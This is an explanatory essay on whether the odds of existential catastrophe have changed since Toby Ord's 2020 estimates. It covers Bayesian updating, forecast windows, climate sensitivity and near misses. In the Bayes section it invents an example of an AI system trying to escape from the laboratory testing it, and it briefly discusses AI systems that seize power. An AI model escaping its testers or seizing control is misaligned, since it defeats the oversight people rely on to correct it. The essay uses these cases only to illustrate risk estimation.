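# Have the odds of a civilisation-ending catastrophe risen or fallen since 2020, and how should a forecaster update on recent events?

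## The question and the 2020 estimates it starts from

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery. None has ever happened, but researchers have tried for several decades to estimate how likely one is. In the best-known estimate, published in *The Precipice* in March 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance over the following hundred years at about 1 in 6.

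Ord finished *The Precipice* before Covid became a pandemic. Since then Russia has invaded Ukraine, and the leading edge of artificial intelligence has moved from programs that play games to language models that millions of people use. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said the question people ask him most is how the risks have changed. To answer it, a forecaster has to judge whether the world has become more dangerous and decide how far to move a small probability that nobody can test by waiting.

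### What Ord estimated

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discussed the table behind the 1 in 6 with Ord in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview from the week his book was published. Some of the smaller rows come from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. "Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI systems whose aims conflict with human aims.

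| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks (dystopias, nanotechnology and so on) | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
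| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All causes | about 1 in 6 | about 17% |

The rows add up to 19%. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one comes true is 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which is close to Ord's total. AI accounts for more than half of the sum. The risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage could all double and the total would rise by less than a third of a percentage point, so on these figures, whether the overall odds have changed since 2020 depends mostly on AI and biotechnology. However, Ord also estimated that war between great powers effectively poses more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war, presumably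 because hostile powers would handle the other dangers worse. The nuclear row alone therefore understates how much geopolitical tension affects the total.

Ord's 1 in 6 already assumes that humanity will respond to the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure for business as usual was about 1 in 3, and that he halved it because he expected near misses and visible demonstrations of the technologies' power to alert people to the danger as the technologies matured. A frightening incident followed by a serious response is therefore part of what he expected in 2020, and gives no obvious reason to move the estimate either way. The estimate should change if the response is better or worse than he expected.

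Ord also dates a catastrophe to the point when it can no longer be prevented, not to when the deaths occur. If that point falls this century, he counts the catastrophe as this century's, even if the collapse comes later.

The 10% in the AI row is the product of two of Ord's estimates, a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that it is unclear whether the 10% covers only systems that seize power for themselves, or also catastrophic mistakes by obedient systems and misuse by people who control very powerful ones. A forecaster who starts from the 10% should decide which of these it includes before updating it.

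Ord wrote in the caption to his table that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. The true total would be about 6% if every estimate were three times too high, and about 47% if every estimate were three times too low. The errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction, but these extremes show how uncertain the total is. The essay's author found even a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for a subject where the order of magnitude may be in doubt.

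### What he has said since

In the 2024 talk, Ord revisited four of the risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but he found many changes and no clear direction for pandemics and AI. He declined to give new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed much.

This verdict is weaker than it may sound. A risk that began at exactly 1 in 1,000 could triple and still round to the same figure, because the halfway point between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 on a scale of powers of ten is about 1 in 316. It is therefore consistent to say that nuclear risk is up and the number stands, but the rise could still be large enough to matter a great deal to anyone working on nuclear policy. The unrecorded change could be even larger in absolute terms for AI, where a rise from 10% to 20% would add more to the total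 than all the natural and environmental risks, nuclear war and engineered pandemics put together.

The published summaries of Ord's later interviews contain no revised risk figure. Those interviews include The Trajectory's *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape* (August 2025) and *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025). In the summary of the second, he describes AI risk as having gone from speculative to serious. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarised a July 2026 conversation in which Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away. By transformative he means capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of scientific progress.

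In 2020, Ord gave even odds that AI more intelligent than humanity would arrive within a century. He now gives even odds that transformative AI will arrive by 2038, and his interval implies somewhat over a 10% chance that it will take more than a hundred years. If these describe the same thing, the first factor in his AI estimate has risen from 50% to something below 90%. Multiplying that by his 2020 figure of 20% for the second factor gives a risk between 10% and 18%. Ord has not published this figure, and he may well have changed his mind about the second factor. There is good evidence that he has not changed his overall number, but not that his view is unchanged.

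### Extinction and global catastrophe

Much confusion in this field comes from comparing estimates of different things. Extinction, the narrowest term, means that no human beings are left. Ord's "existential catastrophe" also covers collapse without recovery and inescapable dystopia. A global catastrophe is less severe, but authors disagree about how much less. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's peer-reviewed 2025 survey of the literature, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at 10% of the world's population. By Ord's figure, Covid may have killed more than 25 million people, about 0.3% of humanity, which is well above the lower threshold and far below the higher one. Forecasting panels commonly ask about the death of more than 10% of humanity within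 five years, and "global catastrophe" has that meaning from here on unless a source uses another.

A change in one of these probabilities need not carry over to the others. Nuclear war is the clearest example. In some models of its effect on the climate, billions of people die, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it unlikely to cause extinction directly. So if nuclear war has become more likely since 2020, a global catastrophe has too, but the chance of extinction has risen by a smaller amount, which depends on what the survivors could rebuild and what other disasters they might face in the meantime.

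### A probability for an event that can happen only once

When an insurer says that a house has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year, the figure summarises what happened to many similar houses. Part of Ord's table rests on evidence of nearly this kind. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or roughly 2 in a billion. The natural risk must have been far smaller. A calculation that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, puts it below 1 in 870,000 per year, which is about 1 in 8,700 per century. (Baum, whom he also cites, objects that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that early humans were not, so that the same eruption might do more harm now.)

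No such record exists for engineered pathogens or for machines more intelligent than people, so the probability of a catastrophe from either can only be a degree of belief. Someone who puts it at 10% considers the catastrophe exactly as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten balls. An urn is a better comparison than a bet because nobody could collect winnings after extinction.

A degree of belief can still be better or worse. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance occurs, and likewise for other probabilities. A reader who commented on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* pointed out that Ord's table contains far too few events, most of them improbable and distant, for anyone to check his calibration. One could check it on other questions, with some reason to hope that the skill carries over, but questions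 that resolve within a year or two are a poor sample of questions about existential catastrophe, which can happen only once.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Whatever number a forecaster starts from, there is a standard rule for revising it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 10% is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

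new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the catastrophe were going to happen, divided by the probability of the same observation if the catastrophe were not going to happen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 10% learns that an AI system has tried to escape from the laboratory testing it. She thinks such an incident had a 60% chance of happening by now if a catastrophe is coming this century, and a 20% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so her odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 3/12, or 25%.

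Now suppose she thinks such incidents were likely either way, with a 50% chance even if everything ends well. The ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. The odds become 1.2 to 9, and the probability is 1.2 divided by 10.2, or 11.8%. The news is just as alarming as before, but it would have been less surprising in a world that turns out safe, which is what people most often forget to consider. The same rule can also lower her estimate. An observation three times as probable in the safe world as in the catastrophic one would take her from 10% to 3.6%.

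For very small probabilities, updating on evidence is almost the same as multiplying by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to very nearly 3 in 1,000, which would still appear as 1 in 1,000 under Ord's rounding.

### The charge of false precision

Many people think estimating these odds is misguided. In *The problem with P(doom)*, an essay on the fashion for quoting one's personal probability of doom, Harford (2026) recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. That method fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.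 His figure therefore does not look like much of a measurement. Such figures may still spread widely. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) notes how specific Ord's figure is and how influential it became, with an Australian politician even using it in a speech.

ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a scholarly version of the complaint. Some of the events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, others have no precedent, so experts rely on judgement, and several hazards may interact in ways too complex to put a likelihood on. He thinks it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork, and he notes that the philosopher David Thorstad finds those for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. A 2008 survey of risk experts gives Ord's total little support, although its overall estimate of 19% for extinction before 2100 is close to it. The 19% covers only extinction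 and a shorter period, and people who read one another's work may converge on a number without any of them having good evidence for it.

Ord replied, in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these dangers without giving numbers. "A serious risk" might mean one in a million, like the chance of dying on a drive to the shops, which is still enough to justify wearing a seatbelt, or it might mean something thousands of times greater. Readers who can't tell which is meant can't disagree with the estimate.

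A stronger form of this reply is that decisions imply numbers whether or not anybody writes them down. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and the same money spent elsewhere would certainly save 80,000 lives. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the measure saves more lives in expectation when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, because a tenth of that risk, multiplied by eight billion, is 80,000. A government that funds the other programme instead is implicitly estimating that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and it may be right.

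The reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that a decision-maker must place the risk above or below some threshold, but not that 10% is a better answer than 3%. Nor does it supply a track record, though Tetlock is now working towards one. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters predict AI-caused losses on a rising scale, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, so that the smaller, more common disasters can help check their judgement of the large ones.

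The objection is somewhat weaker against estimates of the change since 2020 than against the 1 in 6 itself. Two people can start from probabilities that differ tenfold and still agree about the evidence. If both accept a likelihood ratio of 3, the one who began at 10% moves to 25% and the one who began at 1% moves to 2.9%. They still disagree widely about the level of risk, but they agree that the evidence triples the odds. The ratio is also a judgement, and in the invented laboratory incident it depended on whether a safe world would have produced the incident 20% or 50% of the time.

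## Making an old and a new estimate comparable

Two people can agree on how the evidence changes the odds and still disagree about whether the risk has risen, because their figures refer to different things. Before saying "up" or "down", a forecaster should check that the old and new estimates cover the same outcome, period and causes, and are based on the same assumption about how humanity will respond.

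Forecasters can easily overlook what an estimate assumes about how people will respond to the risk. In March 2020 Ord gave both a best guess of 1 in 6 and a business-as-usual figure of 1 in 3. If someone now says 1 in 4, assuming that governments carry on much as they are, the fair comparison is with Ord's 1 in 3, so the new estimate is lower, not higher. That comparison is still loose, because Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that efforts to reduce the risk stay at their present level or that they keep growing at their present pace. Business as usual in 2026 also differs from business as usual in 2020. A best guess avoids this difficulty because it already includes whatever people are likely to do.

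The old and new estimates also need to cover the same causes. This needs the most care for AI, because Ord's 10% may or may not include mistakes and misuse. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists two more unclear cases: systems that pursue what humanity believes it values rather than what it really values, and systems that do harm as a by-product, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy. If Ord's 10% covers only systems that seize power for themselves, a forecaster whose 12% in 2026 also covers all the other cases may be more optimistic than Ord was. A forecaster can count a pathogen designed with the help of AI under either AI or pandemics, as long as both estimates count it under the same heading and only there.

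Old and new estimates are hardest to make comparable when they cover different outcomes. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of extinction, but no formula converts one into the other. If the estimates differ only in the period they cover, arithmetic can often convert them.

### Fixed and sliding windows

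A forecast can run to a set date, such as 2120, or to a set distance, such as the next hundred years. The first has a fixed window, which shrinks as time passes, and the second has a sliding one. To convert between them a forecaster needs the hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, then

chance of catastrophe within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

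Ord's 1 in 6 over a hundred years corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.182% a year, or about 1 in 550. The table applies that hazard to several periods, assuming that the danger has not changed and that no catastrophe has happened before the forecast.

| Forecast | Length of window | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2020, to 2120 | 100 years | 16.7% |
| Made in 2026, to 2120 | 94 years | 15.8% |
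| Made in 2026, to 2126 | 100 years | 16.7% |
| Made in 2026, to 2100 | 74 years | 12.6% |
| Made in 2070, to 2120 | 50 years | 8.7% |

Ord's 16.7% and a new forecast of 12.6% "by 2100" imply the same hazard rate, but the new forecast covers 26 fewer years. A reader who compared the two directly would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen by a quarter. Repeating an old estimate can cause the opposite mistake. A forecaster who in 2020 put the risk by 2120 at 1 in 6, and still does in 2026, has raised her hazard rate from 0.182% to 0.194% a year, perhaps without noticing.

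The same conversion helps with the 2008 survey of risk experts, whose 19% estimate was for extinction before 2100. At a constant hazard, 19% over 92 years becomes 20.5% over a hundred, so the shorter period makes little difference. The main obstacle to comparing the survey with Ord's figure is that extinction is a narrower outcome than the one he estimated.

The sliding window is better for judging whether the world has become more dangerous, because its estimate stays the same if the danger does. But each year's forecast is about a slightly different event, so nobody can hold a forecaster to one prediction over time. A fixed window allows that, though its estimate should fall as time passes without a catastrophe.

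### Steady hazards and one-time transitions

The table assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the century, which suits some risks much better than others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. The encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example.

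Quiet years before a transition do not reduce the risk from it. Suppose that Ord's 10% for AI comes entirely from a transition that could not have happened between 2020 and 2026, and that the rest of his 1 in 6 comes from a constant hazard. The chance of catastrophe by 2120 then falls from 16.7% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2026, about half the fall in the table.

Transition risks also respond differently to news about timing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the arrival of very powerful AI ends in catastrophe. In 2020 she gives a 15% chance that it arrives by 2040 and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2120. By 2026 she has raised the chance for 2040 to 60% and left the chance for 2120 at 90%. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2040 has quadrupled, from 3% to 12%, while her estimate for 2120 is still 18%. She could truthfully report a large increase in risk or no change,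 depending on which window she quotes.

The century's total does change if earlier arrival affects the chance of failure. If she thinks that losing decades of preparation raises that chance from 20% to 25%, her total becomes 22.5%. Earlier arrival could also lower the total. If a successful transition would end other dangers that together pose a 0.1% risk a year, bringing it forward by thirty years would avoid about three percentage points of risk. The entry therefore makes no general presumption for or against delay.

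It also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks are far larger. The second of these premises is doubtful, because nuclear war is human-made but remains a danger for as long as the arsenals exist, and much the same may be true of engineered pandemics once the tools are widespread. If AI is the only clear transition in Ord's table, transitions account for a little over half of his total.

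### Causal and evidential change in climate risk

Even when two estimates match in every other respect, the later one can be lower without the world having become safer. In his 2024 talk, Ord distinguished causal changes, which alter the risk itself, from evidential changes, which alter only what we know about it. Both should change a forecaster's current estimate. But if she learns in 2026 that some danger was always half as large as people thought, she should also halve the figure for 2020, so there is no fall between the two years to report.

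Climate change provides examples of both. Ord divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming the carbon causes and how much damage the warming does.

Climate modellers explore the first question with standard emissions pathways. Many of the direst predictions rest on the worst of the main four, called RCP 8.5. By 2024 Ord thought the world was clearly not on that path and was heading somewhere between the lowest two. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, Ziehn and colleagues (2026), who design the pathways, set out new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, including a medium one based on current policy. They now consider emissions as high as those in the successor to RCP 8.5 implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In *The Retreat Continues*, the political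 scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) puts carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by 2100 at 7,380 billion tonnes in that successor, 3,438 billion in the new high scenario and 2,528 billion in the medium one.

Ord treats the fall in expected emissions as causal, since people responded to the threat and emitted less than they otherwise would have. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, disputes this. He accepts that the old pathway, RCP 8.5, is implausible but denies that cheap renewables or climate policy are the reason. If he is right, it was never a realistic prospect and much of the good news is evidential. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a climate scientist's reply to Pielke, points out that modellers replace the scenarios in every round to match what has happened since, and that RCP 8.5 was originally meant to help span the range in the published literature. This is a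 good answer to the charge that replacing the scenarios amounts to admitting an error, but it does not settle how likely RCP 8.5 was in 2020. A forecaster would need to know that to divide the change into causal and evidential parts.

The second question depends on equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds make it larger and much harder to estimate. When Ord wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C, which had barely changed in forty years. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C, where Ord saw much of the existential risk. The IPCC has since narrowed the likely range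 to 2.5–4°C and now gives a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C. This revision reflects new evidence rather than a change in sensitivity itself.

A rough calculation shows how the two changes combine. In 2020 Ord considered between one and two doublings of carbon dioxide, which at the old range of sensitivity gives 1.5°C to 9°C of eventual warming. Suppose lower emissions cut the upper limit from two doublings to one and a half. The top of the warming range then falls from 9°C to 6.75°C, which is a causal change if policy and technology brought it about. Replacing the old upper estimate of sensitivity, 4.5°C per doubling, with the new one, 4°C, lowers the top of the range further to 6°C, which is an evidential change.

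Newer research on sensitivity is consistent with the IPCC's range but does not firmly establish its upper end. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) derives a 66% interval of 2.17–3.83°C from the observed temperature record. The method relies on a relationship across climate models, so it is not an independent check on them, and that relationship accounts for a little under half of the variation in their sensitivity. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) tests how quickly simulated future measurements would reveal the true value. A low sensitivity might become clear by the end of the century, but a high one would remain hard to estimate even after 80 more years of data. If the climate is dangerously sensitive, forecasters could therefore remain unsure of it for most of the period they are forecasting.

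On the third question, the damage, the evidence has worsened. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects several kinds of serious impact, in some cases by about a degree. Recent reports also point to greater damage. Qazinform's *World 'very likely' to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade* reports that warming of 1.4°C, roughly today's level, is already too much for most tropical coral reefs, and that the ice sheets and the Amazon could suffer severe and lasting changes below 2°C. This change is also evidential, and for ordinary climate damage it may cancel much of the benefit of lower expected warming. It bears less directly on existential risk, because a lower threshold for losing reefs is weak evidence about whether civilisation could survive 6°C.

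The expected temperature has not kept falling either. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly projection of warming by 2100. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the figure for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, and the figure if countries fully deliver their pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. But UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to a change of method, and expected the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. In the 2026 edition, the figure for current policies is still 2.8°C and the figure for pledges has risen to 2.6°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

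In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, one of the report's co-authors, cited the American withdrawal and upward revisions of historical emissions as reasons for the worse outlook. The revisions are evidential, since the gases were already in the air before anyone corrected the count. The withdrawal is causal in so far as it makes the United States emit more. But UNEP also replaced the American pledge in its calculations with a projection from current American policy. If the United States was never going to keep its pledge, part of the rise only corrects an assumption that was too optimistic.

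These are all central projections, but most of the existential risk lies in the extremes. GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish news report on the same UNEP assessment, gives a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C. That much warming would be grave, but 3.4°C is far below the 9°C that Ord could not rule out in 2020. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Ord's was for eventual warming and UNEP's is for 2100.

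Ord's verdict that climate risk has fallen therefore looks right for existential risk, though "mixed" would be a fairer word for climate damage in general. It is much harder to say how far the existential risk has fallen, because his 1 in 1,000 estimate came mainly from the chance of a mechanism that nobody has thought of. In the 2020 interview he said that he had looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas, and that he knew of no mechanism by which climate change could plausibly cause extinction. He compared the possible unknown mechanism to nuclear winter, which scientists did not describe until the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first bombs. A smaller disturbance of the climate presumably makes such a surprise less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much.

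### Combining separate risks into a total

In 2024, Ord rated one risk "down", one "up" and two "mixed". Counting these as a tie gives climate change the same weight as AI, although his estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times larger.

If the risks are independent, the total is one minus the product of the chances of escaping each of them:

total = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

On Ord's 2020 figures, doubling the risk from nuclear war from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the total by 0.08 percentage points, while moving AI risk from 10% to 12% raises it by 1.8. The total rises slightly less than the individual risk does because, in some of the futures where the added catastrophe occurs, another would have happened anyway. Even if climate risk vanished, a rise in AI risk from 10% to 10.1% would cancel the reduction, so a forecaster can be quite certain about the direction of climate and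 nuclear risk and still have almost no idea whether the total has gone up.

Treating the risks as independent is convenient, but some dangers work mainly by making others worse. Ord calls these risk factors and measures each by estimating how far the total risk would fall if it disappeared. He used this method to estimate that great-power war contributes about a tenth of the total. For climate change he estimated a fall of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, so its indirect effect could be up to ten times the figure in its own row of the table.

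The size of an indirect effect depends mostly on which risk it changes. Ord considered a 1 in 20 chance that extreme climate change multiplies the risk from natural pandemics by ten. Since that risk starts at 1 in 10,000, the result is about 1 in 7,000, an increase of less than 0.005 percentage points. He also suggested that the strain ordinary climate change puts on governments might make the risks from AI and engineered pandemics a tenth higher. On his figures, removing that strain would lower the total risk by about 1.1 percentage points. The narrower range of climate sensitivity does little to reduce this effect, because the strain comes from the warming people expect and not from the worst case.

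Risk factors overlap with one another and with the rows of the table, so they need not add up to the total. Ord's 10% for AI already includes the chance that hostile powers will be developing it. A forecaster who raises that figure because relations between the powers have worsened, and then adds a percentage point for great-power war, counts some of the danger twice.

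## How much one event, or one quiet year, should change the estimate

Once an old and a new estimate cover the same thing, any remaining difference between them should come from evidence. Since 2020, the evidence includes many frightening events and also six years without an existential catastrophe. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update on both, and most of the effort goes into estimating the likelihood ratio.

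### From an event to a likelihood ratio

1. Name the rival hypotheses.
2. Ask how probable the event was under each of them, before it happened.
3. Divide one probability by the other.
4. Discount whatever repeats evidence already counted, or whatever the old estimate took for granted.
5. Multiply the odds by the ratio that remains.

"A catastrophe will happen this century" is an awkward hypothesis because it covers so many different futures. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the method requires the forecaster to imagine living in a world where each hypothesis is true, in enough detail to work out what else she would see there. That is easy for a biased coin or a sick patient, but very hard for someone else's theory of how advanced AI will develop.

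It often helps to compare kinds of world instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster thinks the world is either fragile, with a 34% chance of catastrophe this century, or robust, with a 2% chance. She gives the fragile world a 1 in 4 chance, so her overall estimate is 10%. Then something happens that was three times as likely in a fragile world as in a robust one. Her odds on the fragile world go from 1:3 to 3:3, and her estimate rises to 18%. If she had applied the ratio of 3 directly to the odds of catastrophe, she would have reached 25%, which is too high because catastrophe is unlikely even in a fragile world. No amount of evidence of this kind can take her above 34%. To believe a higher figure, she would have to think that the world might be of a third, more dangerous kind.

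The probability in step 2 should cover everything that happened over the period, including the quiet stretches. Suppose a fragile world produces one serious incident a year on average and a robust world one every three years. Over six years, the forecaster would expect six incidents in the fragile world and two in the robust one. If three occur and she updates by a factor of 3 each time, she multiplies her odds by 27 and her estimate reaches 31%. But if incidents occur at random, the chance of exactly three in six years is 8.9% in the fragile world and 18.0% in the robust one. The ratio is about 0.5, so her estimate should fall to 6.5%, because three incidents, though each was alarming, are fewer than a fragile world would normally produce.

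### News that shares a cause

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios together only if the observations are independent within each hypothesis, and news reports rarely are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory loses a sample of a dangerous virus, and that such a loss had a 60% chance of happening by now in a fragile world and a 30% chance in a robust one. Five headlines follow: the first report, a ministry's confirmation, an interview with a technician, an expert's warning and an editorial demanding reform.

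| How the forecaster counts the headlines | Ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate pieces of evidence | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 | 31.3% |
| One fact | 2 | 14.8% |

Later headlines should change the forecaster's estimate only if she doubted the first. Suppose a report like the first would appear 90% of the time if the loss was real and 10% of the time if it was not. The first headline then had a 58% chance of appearing in a fragile world and a 34% chance in a robust one, a ratio of 1.7, which raises her estimate to 13.6%. Confirmation can add another 1.2 points, bringing it to 14.8%, but further coverage of the same loss cannot raise it beyond that.

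Separate discoveries can also share a cause. The LessWrong essay gives the example of someone whose theory of AI led him to be surprised by GPT-4, perhaps because he did not expect training on human feedback to control such a system so well. That surprise is evidence against his theory. If researchers then find other ways of steering the same kind of model, he should lower his confidence in the theory only a little further, because anyone who has accepted the first result should expect the rest. The essay also describes how a person can overcount such evidence without noticing, by remembering many small updates in the same direction, feeling that they add up to a large one, and forgetting that they were all the same update.

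*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a procedure of this kind into AI forecasting. The system calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model, such as one based on a share price's past movements, and then lists other factors that might matter. It drops any factor that the starting probability already reflects, merges or drops those with a common cause, and assigns each remaining factor a multiplier for the odds. The researchers tested it on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, against a version that gathers evidence, discusses it in prose and then picks a number. They scored both by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. With the strongest model, the structured forecasts scored 0.123 against 0.134 on one prediction market and 0.087 against 0.103 on another, and they also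 beat the markets' own prices.

Many of those questions concerned share prices, cryptocurrencies and sport, where a starting probability can be calculated from good data. Nobody has a comparable model for existential catastrophe, so we can't infer from the scores that multiplying judgements together would work there. The check on what the starting figure already includes is still worth copying. Ord's 1 in 6, for instance, already allowed for some near misses and the efforts they would prompt.

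### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe and did not. It is hard to interpret because the annual risk is a product:

risk per year = triggers per year × chance that a trigger escalates

A trigger is anything that could start the disaster, such as a false alarm or an accident. A near miss suggests that triggers are more frequent than people thought, because one occurred, but also that they escalate less often, because the barriers stopped this one.

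An invented example shows how one event changes both factors. Suppose two forecasters base each of their beliefs on a small record of past cases. One thinks triggers are rare, as if she had seen 2 in 40 years, while the other thinks they are common, as if he had seen 20 in 40 years. Both think a fifth of triggers escalate, as if they had seen five triggers and one had escalated. This year a trigger occurs and the barriers hold, so each forecaster adds one case to both records.

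| | Thinks triggers are rare | Thinks triggers are common |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers per year, before | 2 in 40 = 0.05 | 20 in 40 = 0.50 |
| Chance of escalation, before | 1 in 5 = 20% | 1 in 5 = 20% |
| Annual risk, before | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Triggers per year, after | 3 in 41 = 0.073 | 21 in 41 = 0.512 |
| Chance of escalation, after | 1 in 6 = 16.7% | 1 in 6 = 16.7% |
| Annual risk, after | 1.2% | 8.5% |

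The same near miss raises her estimate by 22% and lowers his by 15%. He already expected triggers, so he mainly learns that the barriers worked.

Both forecasters have ignored how the barriers held, which may matter more than anything else about the event. Suppose the first forecaster thinks the barriers are equally likely to be sound, letting 5% of triggers through, or weak, letting 35% through. The average is still 20%. Investigators then find that only the last safeguard worked, and that it worked by luck. If weak barriers produce such a narrow escape in 40% of cases and sound ones in 10%, her odds on weak barriers go from 1:1 to 4:1. The chance of escalation becomes 29%, and her annual risk doubles to 2.1%. Suppose investigators had instead found that the barriers stopped the trigger by a wide margin, which happens in 25% of cases with weak barriers and 85% with sound ones. The chance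 of escalation would then be about 12% and her annual risk 0.9%, slightly lower than before the event. She can't tell which case applies from a headline such as "disaster narrowly averted", so she should make only a small update until someone has investigated.

Most people seem to update in one direction right away. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers judge a near miss to be a success and so feel safer, whatever the calculated risk. In one experiment, all participants saw data on past failures, and some also read a paragraph about near misses so that the researchers could isolate its effect.

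Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied evacuation before a hurricane, cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, with participants whose knowledge of the hazards varied. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes their main finding that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger next time and take bigger risks. The researchers rightly call this illegitimate, because they define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. But someone who feels safer because a well-designed barrier worked may be reasoning well.

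AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace-safety professionals, says people can see the same near miss as "resilient", if they credit the barriers, or "vulnerable", if they credit luck. The interpretation depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures the tendency to see near misses one way or the other. People's scores helped predict how they responded to a new near-miss scenario.

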